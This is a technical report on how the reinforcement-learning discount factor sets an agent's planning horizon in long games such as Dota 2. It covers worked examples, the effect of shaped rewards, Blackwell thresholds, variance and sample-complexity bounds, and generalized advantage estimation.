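# The discount factor as a planning horizon in long-episode reinforcement learning

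## The discount factor and the horizon it sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Some effects of an action appear only much later, so whoever sets up the training has to decide how much a late reward counts relative to an early one. They usually do this with the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma). Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ.

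At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight, one a hundred steps away keeps 37%, and one a thousand steps away keeps about 0.004%. The agent therefore has something like a planning horizon, which a common rule of thumb sets at 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps here. Whether that is enough depends on the task. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of a chess game as about 80 moves, and that of a match of the video game Dota 2 as about 20,000 decisions for the agent OpenAI Five.

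### The basic terms in a three-square game

In a simple example game, a counter starts on the first of three squares, A, B and C, and the finish is just past C. On any square, the agent can walk, which moves the counter one square forward. On A, it can also leap straight to C, but 2% of leaps send the counter off the board and lose the game. Reaching the finish earns +1, falling off earns −1, and every other move earns 0.

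An episode is one run of the game, from A to the finish or the fall. The +1 and −1 are terminal rewards because they come only at the end of the episode. If a designer also gave the agent 0.1 for landing on B or C, that would be a shaped reward, which is an extra reward for an intermediate event that seems to help. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its moves. In serious applications, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. In this game, it is just how often the agent leaps from A.

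The return is the sum of rewards from a given step on, each weighted by its discount. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that the reward for the very next move counts in full. Set γ = 0.9. An agent that walks all the way collects 0, 0 and +1, for a return of 0.81. A leap that lands, followed by one walk, collects 0 and +1, for a return of 0.9. A leap that fails returns −1.

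A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. C is worth 1, since the next move wins, and B is worth 0.9. Walking from A is worth 0.81, and leaping is worth 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.862. If the agent chooses between them with equal probability, A is worth their average, 0.836. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state, so leaping has an advantage of +0.026 and walking one of −0.026. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the others, so at γ = 0.9 this agent would learn to leap.

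The agent can learn before the game ends because each return is the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. After one move from A to B, it can estimate the value of A by adding the reward for that move, 0, to 0.9 times its current estimate for B. This method, called bootstrapping, uses the value function's estimate of a later state in place of rewards not yet observed. If the estimate for B is correct, the result is 0.81, the same as before. If the estimate is a poor 0.5, the result is 0.45, so the error in B's estimate carries over to A's.

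Bootstrapping matters most when episodes are long. OpenAI Five's training data came in 30-second pieces of a match, and only the last piece shows who won. To train a predictor of the winner, Berner and colleagues labelled every earlier piece with the network's own prediction at the end of that piece. A learner can also bootstrap after two steps or fifty. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) combines the estimates for every such delay into one weighted average, called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Its parameter λ sets how far the estimate relies on observed rewards before using the value function.

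### How far ahead a given γ reaches

The rule of thumb comes from adding up the weights. Call the total S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

The discount weights sum to S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves S − γS = 1, so S = 1/(1−γ). This total is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 on every step forever has a return of 100, the same as if it counted the first 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest.

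Discounting still gives some weight to rewards beyond the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. The first n weights add up to (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), so the share of the total weight within n steps is 1 − γⁿ and the share beyond is γⁿ. When γ is near 1 and n is one effective horizon, γⁿ is close to 1/e, or about 0.37, so about 63% of the weight falls inside the horizon and 37% outside it. A single reward exactly one horizon away also keeps about 37% of its weight, since γⁿ is also the weight at delay n. At two horizons γⁿ is about 14%, at three it is 5%, and at five it is below 1%.

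Schulman and colleagues describe a discount below 1 as dropping the effects of an action that arrive much later than 1/(1−γ) steps. But an effect at one and a half times that horizon still carries about 22% of its weight, so a large enough reward at that distance can outweigh small ones close by.

Some papers prefer a cutoff that leaves out almost nothing, and they may also call it the effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen share ε of the weight, which is log ε to the base γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, that is 459 steps, compared with 100 from 1/(1−γ). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a stricter formula, which bounds the absolute error in the return. If no reward exceeds 1 and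 the error may not exceed 0.01, the same γ requires 917 steps. In the rest of this report, effective horizon means 1/(1−γ).

The half-life, the delay h at which a reward's weight falls to one half, is often easier to picture. Setting γʰ = ½ gives h = ln 2 / (−ln γ). For γ near 1, −ln γ is very close to 1−γ, so the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, it is about 69 steps.

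### Discounting as a risk of stopping

The same weights also arise without discounting. Suppose every reward counts in full, but after each step the episode stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The chance that it is still running k steps from now is γᵏ, so a reward due then adds γᵏ times its size to the expected total, exactly as it would under discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher state that the expected total reward up to the random stopping time equals the ordinary discounted value. Such an episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, and about half of episodes have stopped by the half-life. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) accordingly classes discounted problems as finite-horizon and treats the common "infinite horizon" label as a mistake.

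Under a constant risk of stopping, an agent 5,000 steps into an episode has the same expected time ahead of it as it had at the start, so the horizon moves with the agent and never gets closer. With a deadline, the time left shrinks, which can change the best action. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which is the best play only in the final seconds. A constant γ does not produce this behaviour by itself; the state has to include the clock, and the game has to end when the clock runs out.

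In real tasks, the chance that an episode ends usually depends on what the agent does, so assuming a constant chance of stopping is often wrong. In the three-square game, for example, a leap can end the episode immediately, while a walk from A cannot. Setting γ = 0.99 weights rewards as if each move had a 1% chance of ending the game, but a designer who chooses that value need not believe that games actually end this way.

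### From steps to seconds

An effective horizon in steps becomes a time once it is multiplied by the length of a step:

H = T/(1−γ)

where T is the time between one decision and the next. Murphy gives the case of steps of 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.95, which makes 20 steps or 2 seconds. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, so its step lasted 4/30 of a second, or 0.133 seconds. At that rate:

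| γ | Effective horizon, steps | Effective horizon, time | Half-life, steps | Half-life, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 13 s | 69 | 9 s |
| 0.998 | 500 | 67 s | 346 | 46 s |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 444 s (7.4 min) | 2,310 | 308 s (5.1 min) |
| 0.999841 | 6,289 | 839 s (14 min) | 4,359 | 581 s (9.7 min) |

From the top row to the bottom, γ rises by less than 1% while the horizon grows 63-fold. The horizon depends on how far γ is from 1, so rounding γ can distort it. Berner and colleagues report a horizon of 180 seconds and give the discount as 0.9993, but the formula gives 190 seconds for that value. A horizon of 180 seconds requires a γ of about 0.99926.

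Published figures also mix the two measures. When OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five, it gave half-lives for the discount factor, which rose from 0.998 (46 seconds) to 0.9997 (five minutes). The later paper on the same system reports effective horizons. An effective horizon is 1.44 times the half-life, so reading the five minutes as an effective horizon understates the horizon by nearly a third and implies a γ of about 0.99956 instead of 0.9997.

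The horizon in seconds also depends on the step length, which is just as easy to overlook, so a discount factor copied from one system to another means little without it. If an agent acts twice as often with the same γ, its horizon stays the same in steps but halves in seconds. At γ = 0.998, going from 7.5 decisions a second to 15 cuts the horizon from 67 seconds to 33. Raising γ to about 0.999, the square root of the old value, restores the original horizon.

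### Why discount at all

An early reward is sometimes worth more than a later one. Money received now can earn interest, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 1% per step. An outside risk that the episode will end, such as someone switching a robot off, also makes early rewards worth more. In these cases the discount is part of the task, and an agent that ignored it would be making a mistake.

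Another reason to discount is that in tasks that never end, the plain sum of rewards can be infinite, which makes it useless for ranking policies. If one policy earns 1 per step forever and another earns 2, both totals are infinite, but with γ = 0.99 they are 100 and 200. Ranking policies by their average reward per step would also work. Games that are sure to end don't have this problem. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that γ = 1 still gives a finite return when the task comes in episodes.

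Many designers discount even in games that end because it makes learning easier. When the rules of a task are known, a standard method computes values by repeatedly sweeping through the states and updating each one's estimate from those of its successors. With discounting, each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. A guaranteed hundredfold reduction takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds. When the agent has to learn from played episodes, a lower γ also makes its estimates less noisy but introduces a systematic error.

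### Task discount and training discount

The symbol γ can thus stand for two different discounts. People judge the finished policy by the task discount, while the learning algorithm uses the training discount, which may be lower. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) makes a similar distinction. If γ is a property of the environment, the designers want to maximize the discounted sum of rewards. If it is a property of the learner, they want to maximize the total reward and use discounting only to help training. The survey considers the two views mostly equivalent for optimization, but adds that the difference may matter for value alignment, the problem of getting an agent to pursue what its designers intend.

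Schulman and colleagues aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward, so their task discount is 1 and γ is only a setting of the algorithm. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed that an agent planning with a model estimated from data can end up with a better policy if it uses a discount lower than the task's, which shortens its planning horizon.

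The three-square game shows how the gap can hurt. Someone who cares only about winning has a task discount of 1. Walking is then worth 1, because it always wins, and leaping is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 nevertheless leaps, because leaping can win one move sooner, and it loses one game in fifty that it would have won by walking. Its effective horizon of ten steps is more than three times as long as the longest possible game. The agent prefers walking only when γ exceeds about 0.96, which corresponds to a horizon of about 24 steps.

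Dewanto and Gallagher explain that such a threshold exists in any task with finitely many states and actions: there is a critical discount factor above which the same policy stays optimal for every γ below 1. Its value depends on the details of the task and can't be determined from the length of an episode alone.

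## Choosing a horizon when only the final win or loss is rewarded

In the three-square game, the result is never more than three moves away. A match of Dota 2 takes OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps, and if the result is the only reward, its influence has to reach all the way back to the first move. Write T for the number of steps in an episode. At step t, the result lies T − t steps ahead, so its weight is

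γ^(T−t)

For T = 20,000 this gives:

| γ | Effective horizon, steps | Weight at the first move | Weight halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 500 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.999841 | 6,289 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 0.99996 | 25,000 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

At γ = 0.998, the weight on the final reward stays below 1% until about 2,300 steps before the end, which is the last five minutes of a 45-minute match. A tiny weight does no harm by itself, so a horizon this short does not necessarily prevent an agent from playing for the win.

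### Games of equal length

Suppose every match lasts T steps, a win earns 1, and a loss earns 0. A policy that wins with probability p has an expected return of γ^T × p at the first move. Every policy's return contains the same factor γ^T, so the policy with the highest p also has the highest return, whatever the value of γ. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, the return is γ^T × (2p − 1), and the policies rank in the same order. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* proves this for rewards of 1 and 0.

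The argument also applies in the middle of a match, because every action available at step t leads to a result T − t steps away. An agent that could compute its returns exactly would therefore choose the same moves at γ = 0.998 as at γ = 0.99996.

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that discounting does not make chess easier to learn, because there are no earlier rewards for the agent to concentrate on, and that its only effect is to make the agent prefer fast wins. This is nearly correct about which policy is best, though discounting also makes the agent prefer slow losses. This account leaves out how discounting affects a learner whose estimates contain errors.

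### Errors that do not shrink with the weight

Suppose one opening wins 60% of games and another wins 50%. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, their undiscounted values are 0.2 and 0. At the first move of a 20,000-step match, discounting reduces the difference to 0.09 at γ = 0.99996, 0.008 at γ = 0.999841 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.9997. If the value function is typically wrong by 0.01, the agent can distinguish the two openings only at γ = 0.99996.

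The smaller values are a problem because the network's errors don't shrink with them. One network usually has to estimate values for the whole match, including the last minutes, when they are close to +1 or −1, so its errors in the opening do not become 400 times smaller just because the values there do. Random variation between games also hides small differences. At γ = 0.998, even the arithmetic fails, because ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven significant digits and adding 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.1 leaves 0.1.

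In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested and rejected the common explanation that low discount factors perform poorly because they make action gaps too small. An action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state.

Their test problem was a chain of 50 states with a good end on the left and a bad end on the right. The agent chose to move left or right, but some moves went in the opposite direction. Going left was always best, at every γ. The researchers updated every state and action in turn, so the agent did not need to explore, and they counted a run as a success only if the learned policy went left in all 50 states. When the learner kept a separate value for each state, it succeeded at every γ. When it used coarser features that each covered several neighbouring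 states, it failed below a certain γ, and this threshold rose as the features got wider. The coarse features could still represent the correct values exactly, so the failure came from the learning process.

Neither the absolute size of the gaps nor their size relative to the values around them seems to explain the poor results. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times larger, and adding 100 to all values made the relative gaps much smaller, but the results barely changed in either case.

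Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the trouble comes from gaps that differ greatly in size between states. They measured this variation as the standard deviation, across states, of the base-10 logarithm of the non-zero gaps. In a 20,000-step match where the best move always improves the chance of winning by the same amount, this measure would be 5.0 at γ = 0.998, 0.75 at γ = 0.9997 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99996. They had not tested why the variation causes trouble, but they suggested that training on squared errors tends to make errors similar in size everywhere, while states far from the reward need far more accurate values than states near it.

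Their remedy was to learn the logarithm of the value instead of the value itself. A win n steps away is worth γⁿ, and the logarithm of γⁿ is n ln γ, so each extra step changes the learned number by the same amount. Adding a small constant, γᵏ, to the value keeps the logarithm finite when the value is 0, but makes rewards much more than k steps away hard to distinguish from no reward. With k = 200, the new method solved the chain at low discounts even with coarse features.

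Van Seijen and colleagues also applied the logarithm to DQN, a standard deep learning method for Atari video games. In a search over six games, ordinary DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at γ = 0.96, a horizon of 25 steps instead of 100. This is weaker evidence about action gaps than the chain, because they suspect that other effects also helped in the Atari games.

In a long game with a single reward at the end, raising γ is the simpler way to make the gaps more alike. If a move matters equally at the start and the end of a 20,000-step match, its gap at the start is 400 times smaller than at the end with γ = 0.9997, but about half as large with γ = 0.99996.

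### Nearer rewards that outweigh the win

Shaped rewards do more harm, because they can change which policy is best even without any errors. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five with a reward of 5 for a win and about 0.4 for each last hit, counting the gold and experience it earned. A last hit is a killing blow on a creep, a weak computer-controlled unit. Because they subtracted the opposing team's average reward, a loss gave −5, which was 10 less than a win.

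At the first move, γ = 0.9997 discounts the difference of 10 between a win and a loss to 0.025. An agent would gain more from a single last hit than from turning a certain loss into a certain win, if the last hit had no other consequences. At γ = 0.999841, it would give up 96 percentage points of win probability for a last hit, and at γ = 0.99996 about 9 points. OpenAI Five's five heroes shared their rewards to a degree that changed during training. With complete sharing, each hero receives only 0.08 for a last hit. The agent would then give up about 19 points at γ = 0.999841 and 2 points at γ = 0.99996, but at γ = 0.9997 a last hit would still be worth more than turning a certain loss into a certain win.

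Last hits earn gold that makes heroes stronger, and stronger heroes win matches, so collecting gold usually helps the agent win. The short horizon hurts when the two goals conflict, for instance when a hero must choose between collecting gold and defending its base.

Berner and colleagues also multiplied every reward except the win or loss by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. By minute 45, a last hit counted for a tenth of its original value. They did this because late play produces more total reward and would otherwise have drawn learning away from the opening. The reduction also makes the result count for more relative to nearby rewards as the end approaches, but not at the first move.

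### Quick wins and slow losses

Real games end at different times, and the agent can often influence when they end. The factor γ^T then differs between policies and no longer cancels, so discounting can make an agent prefer an earlier finish with a lower chance of winning, as it did with the leap in the three-square game.

Take two plans for a long match. Plan A wins 60% of games and always ends at step 20,000. Plan B wins 55% and always ends at step 15,000. With rewards of 1 and 0, the agent prefers A only if

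0.60 × γ²⁰⁰⁰⁰ > 0.55 × γ¹⁵⁰⁰⁰

which means that γ⁵⁰⁰⁰ must exceed 0.55/0.60, or about 0.917. The effective horizon has to be longer than about 57,500 steps, nearly three times the length of the longer game. With rewards of +1 and −1, plan A has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and plan B of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Now γ⁵⁰⁰⁰ only has to exceed one half, and a horizon of about 7,200 steps is enough. At OpenAI Five's speed, that is 16 minutes instead of more than two hours.

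| Reward for a win | Reward for a loss | Expected reward, plan A | Expected reward, plan B | Horizon above which the agent prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | about 57,500 steps |
| +1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | about 7,200 steps |
| 0 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.45 | any |

Without discounting, all three ways of scoring rank policies identically. The +1 and −1 scores are the 1 and 0 scores doubled, with 1 subtracted at the end of each game, and subtracting the same amount from every game cannot change the ranking. With discounting, the amount subtracted becomes γ^T, which is smaller in a longer game. The subtraction therefore gives the agent an incentive to prolong games, which in this example offsets much of the incentive to finish early.

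The same incentive can make an agent that is behind choose the worse plan. Suppose it can either win 45% of games by step 15,000 or win 40% by step 20,000. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected rewards are −0.10 and −0.20. At any horizon below about 7,200 steps, the agent chooses the plan that loses more often, because the losses come later. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it would choose the 45% plan at every γ. Scoring a loss as −1 and a win as 0 removes the benefit of a quick win but makes stalling attractive to every agent. No choice of zero point removes the distortion in all cases. The advantage of +1 and −1 is that a plan equally likely to win or lose at any given time is worth 0 however long it takes.

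*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* gives a safe range for γ when a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. If no game lasts more than T steps, then γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/T) keeps every policy's discounted return within ξ of its probability of winning, so the policy with the highest return has a win rate within ξ of the best possible. For T = 20,000, keeping the win rate within 5 percentage points of the best requires a horizon of at least about 390,000 steps under this bound.

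That is more cautious than necessary when even the shortest games are long, because only differences in length can change the ranking. If the longest and shortest games differ by D steps, discounting lowers the win rate by at most 1 − γ^D, which is never more than D divided by the effective horizon. The same bound holds when a win is rewarded with +1 and a loss with −1. With D = 5,000, a horizon of 100,000 steps keeps the reduction within 5 percentage points.

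### The discount above which the best policy stops changing

The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite task has a critical discount factor, or threshold. A policy that stays optimal above it is now called Blackwell optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The value of a fixed policy, as a function of γ, is one polynomial divided by another. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so unless it is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. The proof compares only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. So there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two policies' values cross, and above it the ranking of the policies doesn't change. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*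 (2026) describes the result as dividing the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025), which aims to shorten language models' answers, proves that when success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the policies in the last segment have the highest possible chance of success. Among policies that tie on that, they reach success in the fewest steps on average, so above the threshold the preference for quick wins only breaks ties.

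Below the threshold, raising γ can make the agent worse. Suppose a steady plan wins half its games, always at step 10,000. A risky plan wins 10% of games at step 1,000 and another 45% at step 20,000. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the agent chooses the risky plan at horizons below about 6,400 steps because of the early wins, and again above about 64,000 steps because it wins more games overall. In between, it chooses the steady plan. Lengthening the horizon from 5,000 steps to 20,000 therefore lowers its win rate from 55% to 50%. Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build problems with just two policies in which the better one changes as many times as desired as γ increases. So if a longer horizon makes results worse, an even longer one may still improve them.

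The threshold is hard to calculate because it depends on every transition probability and reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived an upper bound for any finite problem whose probabilities and rewards are rational, but it is far too high to use. For the three-square game, which has four states including the end, their formula gives an effective horizon of about 10¹³⁵ steps, while the true threshold is 24.

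*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much smaller set of polynomials determines the threshold. Combining this result with a classical bound on polynomial roots reduces the figure for the three-square game to about 125 million steps, a large improvement but still about five million times too long. Some of the excess is unavoidable in a general formula, because some problems with n states are known to have thresholds that correspond to horizons on the order of 2^(n/3) steps.

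These formulas also require the number of states and a common denominator for all the probabilities, and someone training an agent on Dota 2 knows neither. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, so nobody could list the possible states. The threshold also depends on which policies the learner can represent, as Ayoub and colleagues point out, so changing the network could change it.

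### A first choice of γ

Nobody can calculate the threshold for a game like this, so the first choice of horizon has to be based on game lengths and reward sizes.

1. Record the lengths of a few hundred games in agent steps, using an earlier agent, a scripted one or human players. Note the typical length and how much longer slow styles of play take than fast ones.

2. Decide how much smaller an early decision's action gap may be than that of an equally important late one. For a factor of 20, divide the typical length by ln 20, which is about 3. A 20,000-step game then needs a horizon of about 6,700 steps, or γ = 0.99985.

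3. If game lengths vary, score wins as +1 and losses as −1, and compare a slow plan with a faster one that wins slightly less often. If their expected rewards are a and b, both positive, and the slow plan takes D more steps, the agent prefers it only at horizons above D/ln(a/b). For plans A and B this is 7,200 steps, so 6,700 is slightly too short.

4. If there are shaped rewards, work out how much win probability the agent would give up for each one at the first move. Divide the shaped reward by the difference between the win and loss rewards, then by the weight of the result. If the answer is unacceptable, reduce the shaped reward or lengthen the horizon.

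5. Train agents at several horizons, each twice as long as the one before. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, did this with horizons from 2 to 512 steps, plus an undiscounted run. When the agent had to reach a goal within 2,500 steps, the best horizons ranged from 32 to 512, so finer spacing would have gained little there. For the 20,000-step game, reasonable values are 3,300, 6,700, 13,300 and 26,700 steps, or γ = 0.9997, 0.99985, 0.999925 and 0.9999625.

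6. Compare the trained agents by win rate. Their discounted returns are not comparable, because raising γ increases the return of any policy with a positive expected reward at the end of a fixed-length game, even if it plays exactly as before.

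## Why a discount near one makes values harder to estimate

Longer horizons bring an agent's objective closer to the goal of winning, but they make its values harder to learn. A return that counts rewards over thousands of steps includes the random variation in all of them, and the effect of a single action is small by comparison. Bootstrapping avoids most of this noise, but small errors in the value function can then add up over those steps.

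### Random variation in the return

Suppose every reward has a random part with variance σ², independent of the random parts of all other rewards. Multiplying a number by γᵏ multiplies its variance by γ²ᵏ, and the variances of independent numbers add up. The return therefore has a variance of

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²)

by the same argument that gave the effective horizon, with γ² in place of γ. When γ is near 1, this is about σ² times half the effective horizon. It comes to 250σ² at γ = 0.998 and 3,145σ² at γ = 0.999841, which is 12.6 times as much. In a 20,000-step game without discounting, it is 20,000σ².

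An agent can compare two actions by playing many games with each and averaging the returns. Suppose one action earns σ more than the other within a few steps, and the choice doesn't affect later rewards. The gap between the averages reaches twice its standard error after about 2,000 games per action at γ = 0.998, but only after about 25,000 at γ = 0.999841. The higher discount factor requires more games because it lets in more noise from later rewards, while the extra reward stays almost the same size.

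A longer horizon can reduce the number of games needed to estimate a delayed effect, because it also gives the effect more weight. An effect k steps away has weight γᵏ, so the number of games is proportional to 1/(γ²ᵏ(1−γ²)). Discounts of γ = 0.998 and γ = 0.999841 require the same number of games at a delay of about 690 steps, or a minute and a half at OpenAI Five's speed. At 1,000 steps, the higher discount requires a third as many games as the lower one. The number is lowest when the effective horizon is about twice the delay.

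Rewards in real games are rarely independent. A team that is ahead in Dota 2 may collect more gold than its opponents for minutes. If the correlation between neighbouring rewards is ρ, and it is multiplied by ρ with each further step, the variance of the return is (1+γρ)/(1−γρ) times what it would be with independent rewards. For ρ = 0.9, this factor is about 19 at both γ = 0.998 and γ = 0.999841. In the extreme case, the same random amount affects every reward in an endless episode, for instance because the opponent is unusually weak. The variance is then σ²/(1−γ)², and raising γ from 0.998 to 0.999841 multiplies it by 158, compared with 12.6 for independent rewards.

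If the only reward arrives at a fixed final step T, however, raising γ does not increase the number of episodes needed to compare actions. When that reward has variance v, the return from step t has variance γ^(2(T−t)) × v. Its standard deviation is therefore proportional to γ^(T−t), as is the effect of each action on the return, so raising γ increases both in the same proportion. An agent that averages results needs about 200 games with each opening to tell one that wins 60% of games from one that wins 50%, again by twice the standard error, whatever the value of γ.

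Most single moves affect the return far less than an opening does. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) gives a general formula for measuring the difference. The variance of the return is a sum over steps, with weights 1, γ², γ⁴ and so on. Each step contributes the variance in expected return caused by the agent's choice of action and by chance in the environment at that step. The formula holds even when rewards are correlated, because it counts a change in later rewards at the step where the change becomes predictable.

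In an undiscounted game between equal players, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the result has a variance of 1. Over 20,000 steps, this averages 0.00005 per step, so a typical step changes the expected result by about the square root of that, 0.007, or 0.35 percentage points of win probability. An agent that judges a move by the final result has to detect a change this small in noise with a standard deviation of 1. With an exact value function, it could measure the change after one step, with 20,000 times less variance.

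### Errors that add up under bootstrapping

Real value functions are not exact. A bootstrapped estimate contains γ times the error in the next state's estimate. Suppose that each step also adds a new error of ε, always in the same direction. The total error E then satisfies

E = ε + γE, so E = ε/(1−γ)

An error of 0.001 per step can grow to 0.5 at γ = 0.998 and to 6.3 at γ = 0.999841. In a game where every result is +1 or −1, an error of 6.3 would put the estimate far outside the possible range.

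At γ = 0.999841, the worst-case total error is about 6,289ε. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 56ε. The value estimate for a state n steps before the end of the episode can include at most n errors, so values tend to be most accurate late in a game and least accurate in the opening.

Some methods produce errors that favour one direction. Q-learning, the basis of DQN, estimates the value of each action and bootstraps from the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0. Their estimates are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher estimate is 0.1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.05. Bootstrapping passes this overestimate back to earlier states, where it adds to other overestimates.

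### How many samples a long horizon requires

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many samples a learner needs in the worst case. They assumed finitely many states and actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that the learner can start from any state with any action. The learner tries every combination of state and action equally often and counts which states follow. It then plans as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. If there are N combinations, the learner can keep every error in the optimal values below α, with probability at least 1 − q, by using a number of samples proportional to

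N log(N/q) / ((1−γ)³α²)

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the number of samples needed to evaluate a fixed policy grows as the cube of 1/(1−γ). With rewards up to 1, values can reach 1/(1−γ), so the next state's value can vary by that much between samples. Averaging n samples leaves an error of at most the order of 1/((1−γ)√n), and accumulation over the horizon multiplies it by another 1/(1−γ). By this bound, n must grow as 1/(1−γ)⁴ to keep the total error below α. The bound is loose because the variance of the whole return is at most 1/(1−γ)², so the next state's value cannot vary that much at every step. Spread over the horizon, this variance is about 1/(1−γ) per step, which reduces the fourth power to a cube.

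The problems that require this many samples contain states that the agent is very likely to stay in. A state that gives a reward of 1 per step and that the agent never leaves has a value of 500 at γ = 0.998 and 6,289 at γ = 0.999841. If the learner wrongly estimates a 0.01% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward, its value estimate is 5% too low at the lower discount and 39% too low at the higher one.

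*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) identifies gaps in the 2013 proof that no method can do better. The paper gives a new proof for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each combination, and shows that planning from observed frequencies reaches this limit at every useful level of accuracy. For this kind of sampling, the cube is therefore correct up to a constant factor.

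Raising γ from 0.998 to 0.999841 multiplies the bound on the number of samples by about 2,000, but the increase in a particular task can be much smaller. The largest possible value also grows 12.6-fold, and if the permitted error grows in proportion, the bound rises only 12.6-fold. Zurek and Chen also give a version in which the difference between the best and worst states' optimal values replaces one factor of 1/(1−γ). In a game whose only reward is 1 for a win, this difference is at most 1, so this version of the bound grows 158-fold.

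Some common algorithms need more samples than the formula gives. Chen and colleagues show that the number of samples plain Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), even in a problem with four states and two actions, so the same change in γ multiplies it by 25,000. They link the extra factor to the overestimates that come from taking the highest estimated value. They also show that temporal-difference learning, which evaluates a fixed policy by one-step bootstrapping, needs only the cube, up to logarithmic factors.

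None of these results gives a usable number for Dota 2, where N is extremely large and a neural network has to generalize across states.

### Generalized advantage estimation step by step

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines observed rewards with bootstrapping, starting from the one-step error of the value function V:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t and rₜ is the reward that follows. If V is correct, δₜ on average equals the advantage of the chosen action. A positive δₜ means the step turned out better than V predicted.

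Looking k steps ahead means adding up k of these errors with discounts:

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

The intermediate values cancel in this sum, leaving k observed rewards, plus the discounted value of the state reached after them, minus V(sₜ). A larger k uses more observed rewards and relies less on V, which usually increases noise and reduces bias.

GAE averages the estimates for all k, with weights 1−λ, (1−λ)λ, (1−λ)λ² and so on. The error δₜ₊ₗ appears in every estimate that looks more than l steps ahead, and these estimates have a combined weight of λˡ. The average is therefore

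δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0 this is the one-step error, and with λ = 1 it is the full observed return minus V(sₜ).

The three-square game shows the effect of λ. Set γ = 0.9, and suppose that V is correct for A (0.836) and C (1) but gives B a value of 0.5 instead of 0.9. An agent that walks all the way has one-step errors of −0.386, +0.4 and 0. The true advantage of walking from A is −0.026. The estimate is −0.386 with λ = 0 and −0.044 with λ = 0.95. With λ = 1 it equals the true advantage, because the error in B's value cancels completely.

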